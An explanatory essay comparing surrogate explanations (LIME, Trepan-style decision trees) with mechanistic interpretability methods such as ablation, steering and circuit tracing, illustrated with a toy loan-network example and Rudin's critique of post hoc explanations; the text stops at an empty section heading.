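# Explanations that imitate an opaque model and explanations that let us change it

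## What a model's explanation can be asked to do

A machine-learning model gets most of its behaviour from training, rather than from instructions that engineers write. The engineers write a procedure that adjusts the model to fit a large set of examples. In a neural network, the type of model behind today's language and image systems, training adjusts the weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that people choose how such a model learns but not what it learns.

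A model is opaque when people can observe its outputs but cannot read the reasons for them directly from its code or weights. Large language models are the standard example. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company publishes its research on the subject, introduces these models by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Interpretability research tries to explain why opaque models behave as they do, and it has two broad approaches. Researchers can build a simpler model that gives the same answers and study that instead, or they can find the parts of the opaque model that produce the behaviour and describe what those parts do. Either kind of explanation may satisfy someone who wants to know what the model will do next. People who operate these models often also want to correct one fault, such as a lending model's bias against certain districts, without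 disturbing anything else. An explanation can let them predict the model's behaviour perfectly without helping them correct the fault.

### Surrogates, internals and two places to intervene

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for an opaque one. A global surrogate covers all the inputs of interest, while a local surrogate covers only those near a given case. The widely used method LIME produces local surrogates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes LIME as making small changes to the input of a single decision and fitting a linear model around that decision. For a loan applicant, the linear model might show that debts counted heavily and age hardly at all.

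Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate's answers match the original model's, whether or not those answers are correct. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how well linear surrogates fit neural networks that predict a number. He found several that matched their network closely but did worse on the task than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

Fidelity means agreement on a stated set of questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines when one language model can stand in for another whose internals are closed to outsiders. It compares eleven models, pair by pair, on yes-or-no reading questions. The squared correlation between two models' leanings towards yes or no had a median of 0.72. The median fell to 0.45 when the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far each deletion shifted the two models'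 leanings. An even stricter test compares the responses inside the models, which requires access to both.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain-scanning study that found "emotional" responses in a dead fish, gives the general form. An explanation *e* is good to the extent that it keeps this quantity small:

L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

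Here μ is the mix of questions and D measures the error on each. The formula doesn't fix μ, so we have to choose it based on what the explanation is for. Describing the model requires questions about what it does on ordinary inputs, while controlling it requires questions about what happens after an intervention, and it matters where we intervene.

An input intervention changes what the model receives, such as a prompt or a postcode. An internal intervention changes the computation itself. As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, in components that range from single units (often called neurons) to whole layers. An engineer with access can change an activation, a component or a weight and let the rest of the computation run as before. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its activation with a neutral value, to see what depends on it.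 Steering adds to or scales a direction in the activations while the model runs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interventions by whether they target prompts, activations, features that researchers have extracted from activations, or weights. Fitting a surrogate to a model's inputs and outputs provides evidence only about interventions on prompts.

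### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. A doctor who asks what a symptom indicates about a disease wants to know about an association. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about an intervention. Whether yesterday's headache would have gone without the aspirin is a counterfactual, a question about one case that has already happened. Evidence from a lower level does not in general settle a question on a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to the other two kinds of question.

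Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to refusal, where a language model declines a request, usually a harmful one. Here *y* = 1 when the model refuses, *y* = 0 when it complies, and *h* stands for the activations at some layer.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it doesn't, then checks whether the layer's activations, *h*, predict the outcome, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal is decodable from this layer, but she can't conclude that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the outcome.

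She reaches the level of intervention by forcing the layer to take a chosen value, h̃, leaving the rest of the computation intact, and comparing the refusal rate p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary one. If the rates differ, she can claim that intervening on this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. The difference doesn't show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt built to get round the model's training). Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* that steering along clearly distinct directions raised refusal rates in nearly the same way, so success with one direction doesn't identify it as the mechanism.

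A counterfactual question is about a single run that went wrong. Given the prompt, the activations and the model's harmful response, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? A correct answer for that run may not hold for other prompts.

In Pearl's scheme, answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: inferring the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, changing the one thing in question, and recomputing with the hidden factors held at their inferred values. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual experiments on activations perform only the second step. The full standard seems easier to meet for a network without any randomness, since an engineer can rerun the same prompt with everything else identical. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when the second step alone is equivalent to all three in transformers, the design behind current language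 models. They also offer some evidence that interpretability researchers may overstate their results. In a pilot study, they rated 186 claims from 50 papers, and roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. But that count depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, and they grant that some of this wording may be convention.

### Three loan networks with the same behaviour

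An example small enough to check by hand shows how much it matters where we intervene in a model. A lender's model receives one input about each applicant, *a*, which is 1 if the postcode is on a list of flagged districts and 0 if it is not. It has two outputs, a refusal of the loan and a fraud alarm that sends the file to an investigator. The model could be any of three networks.

- Network 1 has a unit h = a for the refusal and a separate unit g = a for the alarm. It refuses if 2h is at least 1, and raises the alarm if g is 1.
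- Network 2 is the same except for a duplicate refusal unit, h′ = a. It refuses if 2h + 2h′ is at least 1.
- Network 3 has the single unit h = a. It refuses if 2h is at least 1, and raises the alarm on the same condition.

For a flagged applicant the refusal sums are 2, 4 and 2, all above the threshold. For anyone else they are 0. One rule therefore describes all three networks: *if the postcode is flagged, refuse the loan and raise the alarm; otherwise do neither.* Its fidelity is 100%, measured on every possible input rather than a sample, since there are only two.

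We can also use the rule to answer every question about changing the postcode, on each of Pearl's levels. It gives the outcome associated with a flagged postcode and the outcome if the applicant moved. Because nothing else enters the computation, it also shows whether an applicant the network refused yesterday would have got the loan from another address. This is enough for an applicant who wants to know what prevented her from getting the loan.

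Suppose the lender wants to stop refusing loans because of postcodes but keep the fraud alarm. Reporting *a* = 0 for everyone would remove both the refusals and the alarm, and editing the rule would not change the network. So an engineer opens the network, notices that h is active whenever the network refuses a loan, and sets h to 0. The table shows the outcome for a flagged applicant.

| | Untouched | Postcode changed to unflagged | h set to 0 |
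|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Refusal and alarm | Neither | Alarm only |
| Network 2 | Refusal and alarm | Neither | Refusal and alarm |
| Network 3 | Refusal and alarm | Neither | Neither |

Network 1 now behaves as the lender wished. Its refusal sum has dropped to 0, and g, which the engineer did not touch, still triggers the alarm. In network 2, the duplicate unit supplies a sum of 2 by itself, so the refusals continue. Network 3 grants the loan, but its fraud alarm no longer works because it depended on the same unit.

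The two failures need different fixes. In network 2 the engineer must set h and h′ to 0 together. In network 3 no value of h will work, because the two outputs share one condition and always agree. She must instead change the weight on the connection between h and the refusal from 2 to 0, and leave the connection between h and the alarm unchanged. The rule is equally true of all three networks, so she cannot use it to determine which fix she needs.

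In this example, the lender could solve the problem by overruling the refusal output, without opening the network, because the postcode is the only ground for refusal. A realistic lending model refuses loans for many reasons through the same output, so overruling it would discard the good reasons along with the bad one.

The formula for L(e) lets us measure the error that comes from leaving h out of the rule. Suppose we give equal weight to three questions: what happens to an unflagged applicant, to a flagged one, and to a flagged one when h is 0. Each wrong answer counts as an error of 1. Without a term for h, the rule can only predict that setting h to 0 changes nothing. Its average error is therefore one third for networks 1 and 3, and zero for network 2. The zero is luck, since the rule would fail on network 2 as well if we added a question in which both h and h′ are 0.

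Looking inside a network does not by itself prevent errors. In network 1, the alarm unit g is active exactly when the network refuses, so a search for correlations would pick out g as readily as h. But with g set to 0, the network still refuses everything it refused before. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the general distinction between information that a researcher can decode from a network and information that the network's later computations use.

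Ablation can mislead as well. In network 2, h is sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Forcing h to 1 for an *unflagged* applicant makes the sum 2, so the network refuses, yet setting h to 0 has no visible effect, which might suggest that h is idle. Joshi and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which researchers show that changing some component is enough to shift a behaviour and then report the component as the mechanism.

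*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network very similar to network 2. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only A, only B, or both reproduces the outputs without error. Choosing the shortest explanation still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. If the explanation must also predict what happens when someone forces A on and when someone forces B on, only the one that names both units is correct. Statisticians use the term identifiability for whether the available evidence singles out one explanation in this way.

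### Removal and preservation

The lender wanted a surgical edit, which is an internal change that removes or alters one behaviour and leaves the others as they were. An edit passes the removal test if the target behaviour is gone, and the preservation test if everything else is unchanged. Setting h to 0 passes both tests in network 1, fails the removal test in network 2 and fails the preservation test in network 3.

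Large networks show both problems. Sometimes researchers ablate a component and the behaviour persists because other pathways compensate, which they call a "hydra effect". Network 3 corresponds to what Barez and colleagues call a polysemantic neuron, which responds strongly to two distinct concepts. Manipulating it affects the behaviour tied to each.

Edits to the toy networks are easier to check than edits to real ones in at least two respects. The duplicate unit in network 2 was active all along, so a patient engineer could have found it before making the edit. In language models, Hu and colleagues note, later components can partly compensate *after* an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) is ablated, and the amount of compensation varies from input to input. An edit might therefore pass the removal test on one set of prompts and fail it on another.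 Neuroscientists have found a similar problem in zebra finches. Silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues use this case to distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the job the part does.

Preservation is hard to test for a different reason. The loan networks have only one other behaviour to protect, but a language model has an indefinite number, and a test can cover only those that somebody thought to list. Results on both tests always depend on the inputs and behaviours that the testers chose.

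Barez and colleagues write that removing a capability without degrading others *may* require locating the components, or the region of activation space, that encode it. They seem right to hedge. The loan example proves that models that behave the same can respond differently to the same edit, but not that an engineer must understand a network before she can repair it. She could, for instance, try several edits and keep whichever passed both tests.

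Behaviour is still relevant to what goes on inside a model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research is misleading. They point out that odd results in edge cases and patterns of breakdown help researchers to narrow down the possible mechanisms, and that a part's role becomes clear only through its effect on what the whole system does. The evidence that distinguished the three loan networks was also behaviour, observed after an internal change. Williams and colleagues do claim that mechanistic explanations support intervention because they identify the parts responsible, whereas a merely descriptive model does not aim to capture causal structure.

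### Two meanings of "top-down", and four positions

Researchers often sort explanations into "top-down" and "bottom-up". Bottom-up fairly consistently means starting from the components and building towards an account of the behaviour. Top-down has two meanings. In *UniCog* (2026) it means starting from observable behaviour, while elsewhere it means starting from a high-level idea and looking for it inside the network. That idea may be a concept, as in representation engineering, a family of methods that finds and manipulates patterns of activation across many units. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) uses representation engineering as its example of top-down work. The idea may also be a whole algorithm, as in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), where top-down means that a researcher first proposes an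 algorithm and then tries to align it with the network.

A top-down explanation can start from a model's behaviour and never examine its internals, as with the loan rule. It can also start from a concept and locate it in the model's activations, which gives us something to ablate or steer when we want to correct the model. The term "top-down" does not distinguish between these. *UniCog*, for example, applies it to both saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered, and representation engineering.

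Researchers hold four positions on what an explanation must contain. Some imitate the model with a simpler one and hold that, if its fidelity is high enough, it gives people what they need from an explanation. Others take the model apart and want an account of its components and their causal connections. The more ambitious among them want a complete account, even if it takes a lot of resources. Proponents of causal abstraction accept a simplified, high-level model if interventions on it have the same results as interventions on the matching parts of the network. Pragmatists would correct models without waiting for a full explanation and judge each method by its results on tasks they can test today. One of them, the researcher Neel Nanda, described his team's change of course in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

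## The case for explaining a model by imitating its behaviour

Most people affected by an opaque model's decisions cannot inspect its internals. A loan applicant, or a hospital that buys risk scores from a vendor, can at best submit cases and see the outputs. Supporters of global surrogates think this access is usually enough. If a surrogate's fidelity is high, people can use it to predict the model's decisions, contest them and look for faults.

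### Extracting a decision tree

The usual global surrogate is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the input that ends in a verdict. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), presented a program called Trepan that builds such a tree from a neural network. For a lending network it would work like this:

1. Trepan runs the network on the applications in its training data and labels each one with the network's decision, right or wrong.
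2. It finds the question that best separates the refusals from the approvals. A question can combine conditions, such as "are at least two of these three true?"
3. Each answer opens a branch, and fewer real applications reach each new branch. Where they run short, Trepan makes up applications that meet the conditions on that branch, fills in the other values at the frequencies found in the training data, and runs the network on them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before settling on a question.
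4. It extends the branch with the highest score for reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity here counts only those cases.
5. It closes a branch once nearly all the cases there get the same decision, and it stops altogether at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

An ordinary tree-growing program has no equivalent of step 3, so it must choose its deeper questions using the few examples that are left. Craven and Shavlik compared the two approaches on heart disease, congressional votes and two DNA problems. Trepan's trees agreed with the networks they imitated on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They also predicted the true outcomes better than trees that a standard program grew directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant on one of the DNA problems. For heart disease, the accuracy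 was 81.8% for Trepan's tree, 71.0% for the standard tree and 84.5% for the network.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, refined the sampling and proved that, with enough samples, the extracted tree converges on the one the same procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree may still differ from the model. Convergence is also slow. When they extracted ten trees from one model, using 2,000 samples per question, pairs of trees matched on 52% of their nodes on average. With 20,000 samples the figure was 67%, so two people who explained the same model this way would still have got partly different flowcharts.

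More recent methods search for the best tree of a given size instead of building a tree by adding questions one at a time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that these methods can produce surrogates if the user replaces the true labels with the opaque model's outputs.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

For a model f that sorts inputs into classes, Bastani and colleagues define the fidelity of a tree T on inputs held back from the fitting:

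fidelity(T) = (number of test inputs x for which T(x) = f(x)) / (number of test inputs)

This equals 1 minus the error L(e) defined earlier when every question is about an ordinary input and each wrong answer counts as 1.

A large enough tree can match almost any model, but nobody can read it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the designer's problem as a sum to minimise, which amounts to this:

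(disagreement between g and f on U) + λ × (complexity of g)

Here g is the surrogate and U is the set of inputs the explanation must cover. Complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much fidelity the designer will give up for a simpler surrogate.

The choice of U matters as much as λ. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) define a surrogate's coverage as the size of the region it applies to, and show that reducing coverage allows a better trade-off between fidelity and simplicity. In one toy example, a tree with seven leaves matched a classifier on 92% of a grid of inputs. On a smaller region, a tree of the same size could match the classifier at least as well, or a smaller tree could match it equally well.

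Poyiadzi and colleagues also fitted linear surrogates to a neural network around a single case, using circles of different radii. One feature had a positive coefficient in the widest circle but a negative one closer to the case, so anyone who relied on the widest surrogate would have changed that feature in the wrong direction. But a surrogate for a tiny region applies to hardly any other cases, so they suggest fitting surrogates at many radii and checking where the coefficients settle.

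A simple surrogate can still imitate a model poorly even when it covers only a small region. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that, on five datasets, the local fidelity of linear surrogates fell quickly as the neural network became more complex. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three layers, while trees with neural-network components remained faithful. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of test cases where the local fit is acceptable and flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

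### What people can do with a surrogate

The method needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model, including one whose owner keeps it secret. If a vendor replaces the model, an auditor can run the same procedure on the new one.

People can also work through a small tree by hand. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students questions about a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) for predicting diabetes risk. Each student used both an extracted tree with 31 nodes and a shorter list of if-then rules, and they did at least as well with the tree. When asked which part of the explanation applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. All the students had a background in machine learning, so the study is weak evidence of how patients would cope.

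The same tree exposed a fault. It classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have acted to reduce their risk. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in both the forest and the data. Anyone who relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it. A ranking of influential features would have missed this, since none of the diagnoses was in the top 40. However, the forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.24.

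For people subject to a decision, the main attraction of a surrogate is advice on how to get a different outcome. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that can fit a tree of depth three to a neural network's decisions, derive rules about what would have to change, and check those rules against the network. Surrogates should do well at this because it involves interventions on the model's inputs. In the diabetes study, the tree gave the same answer as the forest on all four questions the researchers checked, including ones about changing a patient's habits.

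Explanations that imitate a model's behaviour are less useful for appeals. An applicant who wants a loan next year can use any rule that predicts the lender's decision, but to argue that the lender refused her on unlawful grounds, she needs to know the grounds it actually used. Babic and Cohen (2023) call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" and think they are often of very little value to legislators.

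Another argument, from philosophy, is that people can understand something through a model they know to be false. Physicists, for example, explain how gases behave by treating molecules as infinitely small and never colliding. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares very simple surrogates with such toy models but finds that the surrogates fit neither of the two standard accounts of idealisation. A Galilean idealisation leaves out detail that scientists hope to restore once they can handle it, but restoring all of a surrogate's detail would bring back the opaque model. An Aristotelian idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference. Many equally accurate surrogates can use different features, so a surrogate's accuracy cannot show that it has isolated those factors.

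Páez therefore holds that a surrogate is valuable for what people can do with it. On his account, people understand a model if they can tell how combinations of inputs affect the output and reason correctly about what would happen if the inputs were different. He requires that the surrogate approximate the model reasonably well and that user studies show people can interpret it. The second condition is demanding, since in a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies. He also concedes that surrogates are "clearly inadequate" for developers who want to intervene on a model's algorithm or implementation.

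### Correcting a model from outside

That concession rules out targeted edits, but supporters of surrogates can still correct a model in other ways, such as changing the data and retraining. In the diabetes case, developers could add each patient's recent doctor visits to the records, so the model wouldn't have to infer them from nail infections. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly. Rudin's most accurate models could be understood without a surrogate, so the project is better evidence for repairing data than for using surrogates to guide the repair. Retraining can also change behaviour that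 developers meant to keep.

A second option is to add a rule outside the model. For the three loan networks, the lender could run the network twice on each application, taking the loan decision from a run with the postcode reported as unflagged and the fraud alarm from a run with the real postcode. Using only the first run would silence the alarm too. Running the network twice works for all three networks, including the two in which setting h to 0 failed, and it would keep a realistic model's other reasons for refusal. However, the fault must depend on an input the lender can neutralise. If other inputs reveal where an applicant lives, the bias may survive.

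The third option is to deploy the surrogate in place of the original model. On Craven and Shavlik's four problems, this would have lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points, but an engineer could find every question about postcodes in the tree, remove them and work out exactly which decisions would change. Distillation also replaces the original, but with a second network trained on the first one's outputs, which can't be read the way a tree can.

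### Rudin's dilemma

If a surrogate is good enough to deploy, why keep the opaque model? The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin turned this question into the best-known objection to surrogates. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

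Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. She also warns that adding a surrogate gives developers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

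Her remedy is to build a readable model from the start. She argues that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Two of Páez's three main examples support her at least as much as they support him, because researchers fitted both models directly to data on outcomes, without imitating an opaque model. One is a bail checklist with two features that performed about as well as random forests using 64, and the other is a list of rules for predicting strokes.

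Rudin is right about the first half of the dilemma whenever the faithful surrogate is also readable, but it may not be. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest into the smallest single tree with identical behaviour. That tree may still be too large to read, and finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases. The opaque model may also be useful for producing its own replacement, as it was when Trepan's trees outperformed those grown from the data alone.

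The second half depends on users not knowing where the surrogate is wrong, but they can often find out in an individual case. One query to the model shows whether the surrogate agrees with it about an applicant, and another shows whether the recommended change would have reversed the decision. Advice checked this way can be reliable even if the surrogate's overall fidelity is only 90%. The check doesn't answer the COMPAS objection, because it confirms the model's answer without showing how the model reached it.

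Nor is imperfection peculiar to surrogates. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, leaving out smaller terms, any model with a completely faithful explanation satisfies

(average surprise at the correct output) + (length of the explanation) ≥ (average complexity of the correct output)

Surprise is −log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, so it is low for a good model. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. A good model of a complicated task therefore cannot have a short, completely faithful explanation. The result also covers explanations of a model's internals, since internal states can count as part of the output. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for the application. Their theorem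 sets no limit on explanations that are, say, 98% faithful.

It then matters where the errors fall. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, distinguishes average error from worst-case error, since an explanation with a small average error can still be seriously wrong on some inputs. *SIDEs* (2024) gives an example from environmental science. To save computation, Dutch modellers of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms spread much further. This assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. Surrogates can distort comparisons between groups in a similar way. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) shows that whether a surrogate preserves a model's fairness properties depends more on the gaps in fidelity between groups than on overall fidelity.

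### Faults that affect few people

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and a surrogate with 98% fidelity, so the surrogate and the model disagree about 200 of them. Suppose also that the model has a fault: it refuses anyone who has recently moved and has a short credit history, whatever their income. This affects 1% of applicants, or 100 people. A surrogate that approves all 100 has missed the fault, yet it could disagree with the model about another 100 people and still have 98% fidelity. Its fidelity would then be zero for the people affected by the fault and about 99% for everyone else.

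If a fault affects a share p of the inputs, a surrogate with fidelity of 1 − p or lower can miss every case of it. For this fault, fidelity would have to exceed 99% to guarantee that the surrogate reproduced even one of the wrongful refusals, and none of Trepan's four trees reached 98%.

Trepan's method of choosing branches is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but it is poor at finding rare problems, which makes such a miss more likely. It scores each branch by reach × (1 − fidelity), which is the share of all cases that lie in the branch and on which the tree and the network disagree. The fault can add at most 0.01 to any branch's score. A branch that holds half the applicants with 97% fidelity scores 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, so Trepan would extend it before a branch whose only errors came from the fault. With a limit of 15 questions, it might never get to the fault.

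Supporters can reply that an auditor doesn't have to sample applicants at random. Trepan can already fix some features and fill in the rest. An auditor who suspects the fault could generate 1,000 applicants with a recent move and a short credit history, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about ten. If the model refused nearly all of them, she could change only the credit history and see whether the refusals stopped. She could also fit a separate surrogate to this group and report its fidelity there. This would, in effect, change μ, the mix of questions on which she judges the explanation. Some of her invented applicants might combine values that no real person has, so she would need to check the result against real applications.

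This reply works well when someone already suspects the fault, but otherwise the auditor has to search for it. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 9,120 ways to fix the values of three of them. Running 1,000 queries for each would take about nine million runs, which is manageable for a small lending model. The diabetes data had 384 features, and if all of them were yes-or-no, the same search would take about 75 billion runs. The input to a language model is free text, so an auditor could not even list the combinations to try.

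## The case for taking the model apart

An auditor who can only submit inputs to a model has to guess which ones will expose a fault. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside the model for the parts that produce a behaviour and work out what activates them. Much of the justification for this work comes from philosophers of science, who distinguished prediction from explanation long before language models existed.

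### Prediction and explanation

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that closely reproduced the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. They warned that the equations did not show how the membrane lets charged particles through, and biologists identified the proteins responsible only later. The philosopher Carl Craver uses this episode to distinguish models that "save the phenomena", or reproduce what we observe, from models that describe a mechanism. For Craver, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce the phenomenon. A part belongs to it if changing either the part or what the whole does changes the other.

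The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should tell us what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm. On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X that could affect Y only through X would change Y.

The rule for the three loan networks passes this test when we change an applicant's postcode but not when we change a unit, so by Craver's standard it does not describe a mechanism.

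Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this line of thought to neural networks. They argue that methods such as LIME answer a narrow question for a particular person, and that combining many such answers doesn't explain how the whole system works. They also extend this criticism to methods that cover whole models. They would prefer researchers to study a trained network the way biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into sub-functions, assigning each one to a part, and manipulating the parts to check those assignments.

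Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that mattered doesn't explain why it outweighs the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new images. Kästner and Crook add that no one would have foreseen the mistake from ordinary reliability testing.

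The example is good evidence that knowing a model's parts can help people choose which inputs to try. But anyone who had thought of sticking labels on fruit could have found the fault without looking inside the model, and explaining the fault does not repair it. Kästner and Crook also cite a 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which required that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to intervene in their operation. An overseer who can overrule the system or switch it off arguably meets that requirement without understanding any of its parts. Kästner and Crook concede that their approach may take far more time and labour than the methods they criticise.

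### How circuit tracing works

It isn't obvious what the parts of a large language model are. Besides attention layers, these models have MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which use many neurons to process the information at each position in the text. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

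Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with the overlap by training a second, more readable network alongside the model. It is a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A penalty during training keeps most of its features at zero on any given input, so people can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

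a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the model's activations on the way into layer ℓ. The encoder matrix W_enc turns them into feature values, and JumpReLU sets to zero any value below a threshold, which leaves a(ℓ). Each decoder matrix W_dec converts the features of one layer into a contribution to layer ℓ's output. Their sum, ŷ(ℓ), is the transcoder's estimate of the true output y(ℓ). Training minimises

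(sum over layers of the squared distance between ŷ(ℓ) and y(ℓ)) + λ × (a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features)

Designers of surrogates face a similar trade-off, with simplicity in place of sparsity. Circuit tracing is therefore also a form of imitation, although it copies each layer's output rather than only the final answer. A transcoder can match those outputs through steps the model doesn't take.

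The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. A smaller research model with 18 layers was easier to copy. A transcoder with 10 million features, 88 of them active on average, reconstructed it with an error of about 11.5%.

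Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The decision trees in Trepan's experiments scored far higher, but they chose between a handful of classes rather than many thousands of tokens.

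Half is too low for a stand-in, so the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors the model uses to keep its activations in range. Then, at every layer and position, they measure the difference between the true output and the transcoder's estimate and add it back as an error term. The local model's activations and output match the original's exactly on that prompt, but the error terms guarantee this match however inaccurate the transcoders' estimates are.

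Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the remaining arithmetic simple enough to draw. In an attribution graph, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct routes between them. A feature's value before the threshold is the sum of the edges that lead into it.

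Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 4 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and 2 from error nodes, for a total of 7. According to the graph, removing the "Dallas" contribution would leave 3. That is true in the local replacement model, where the errors are fixed numbers. In the original model, the 2 from error nodes might also depend on "Dallas", and the graph can't represent this because no edge leads into an error node.

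Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group related features by hand. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts become one box in a diagram.

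At this point the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Across pairs of features, the influence assigned by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after the intervention but much less accurate many layers later.

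### From Austin to Sacramento

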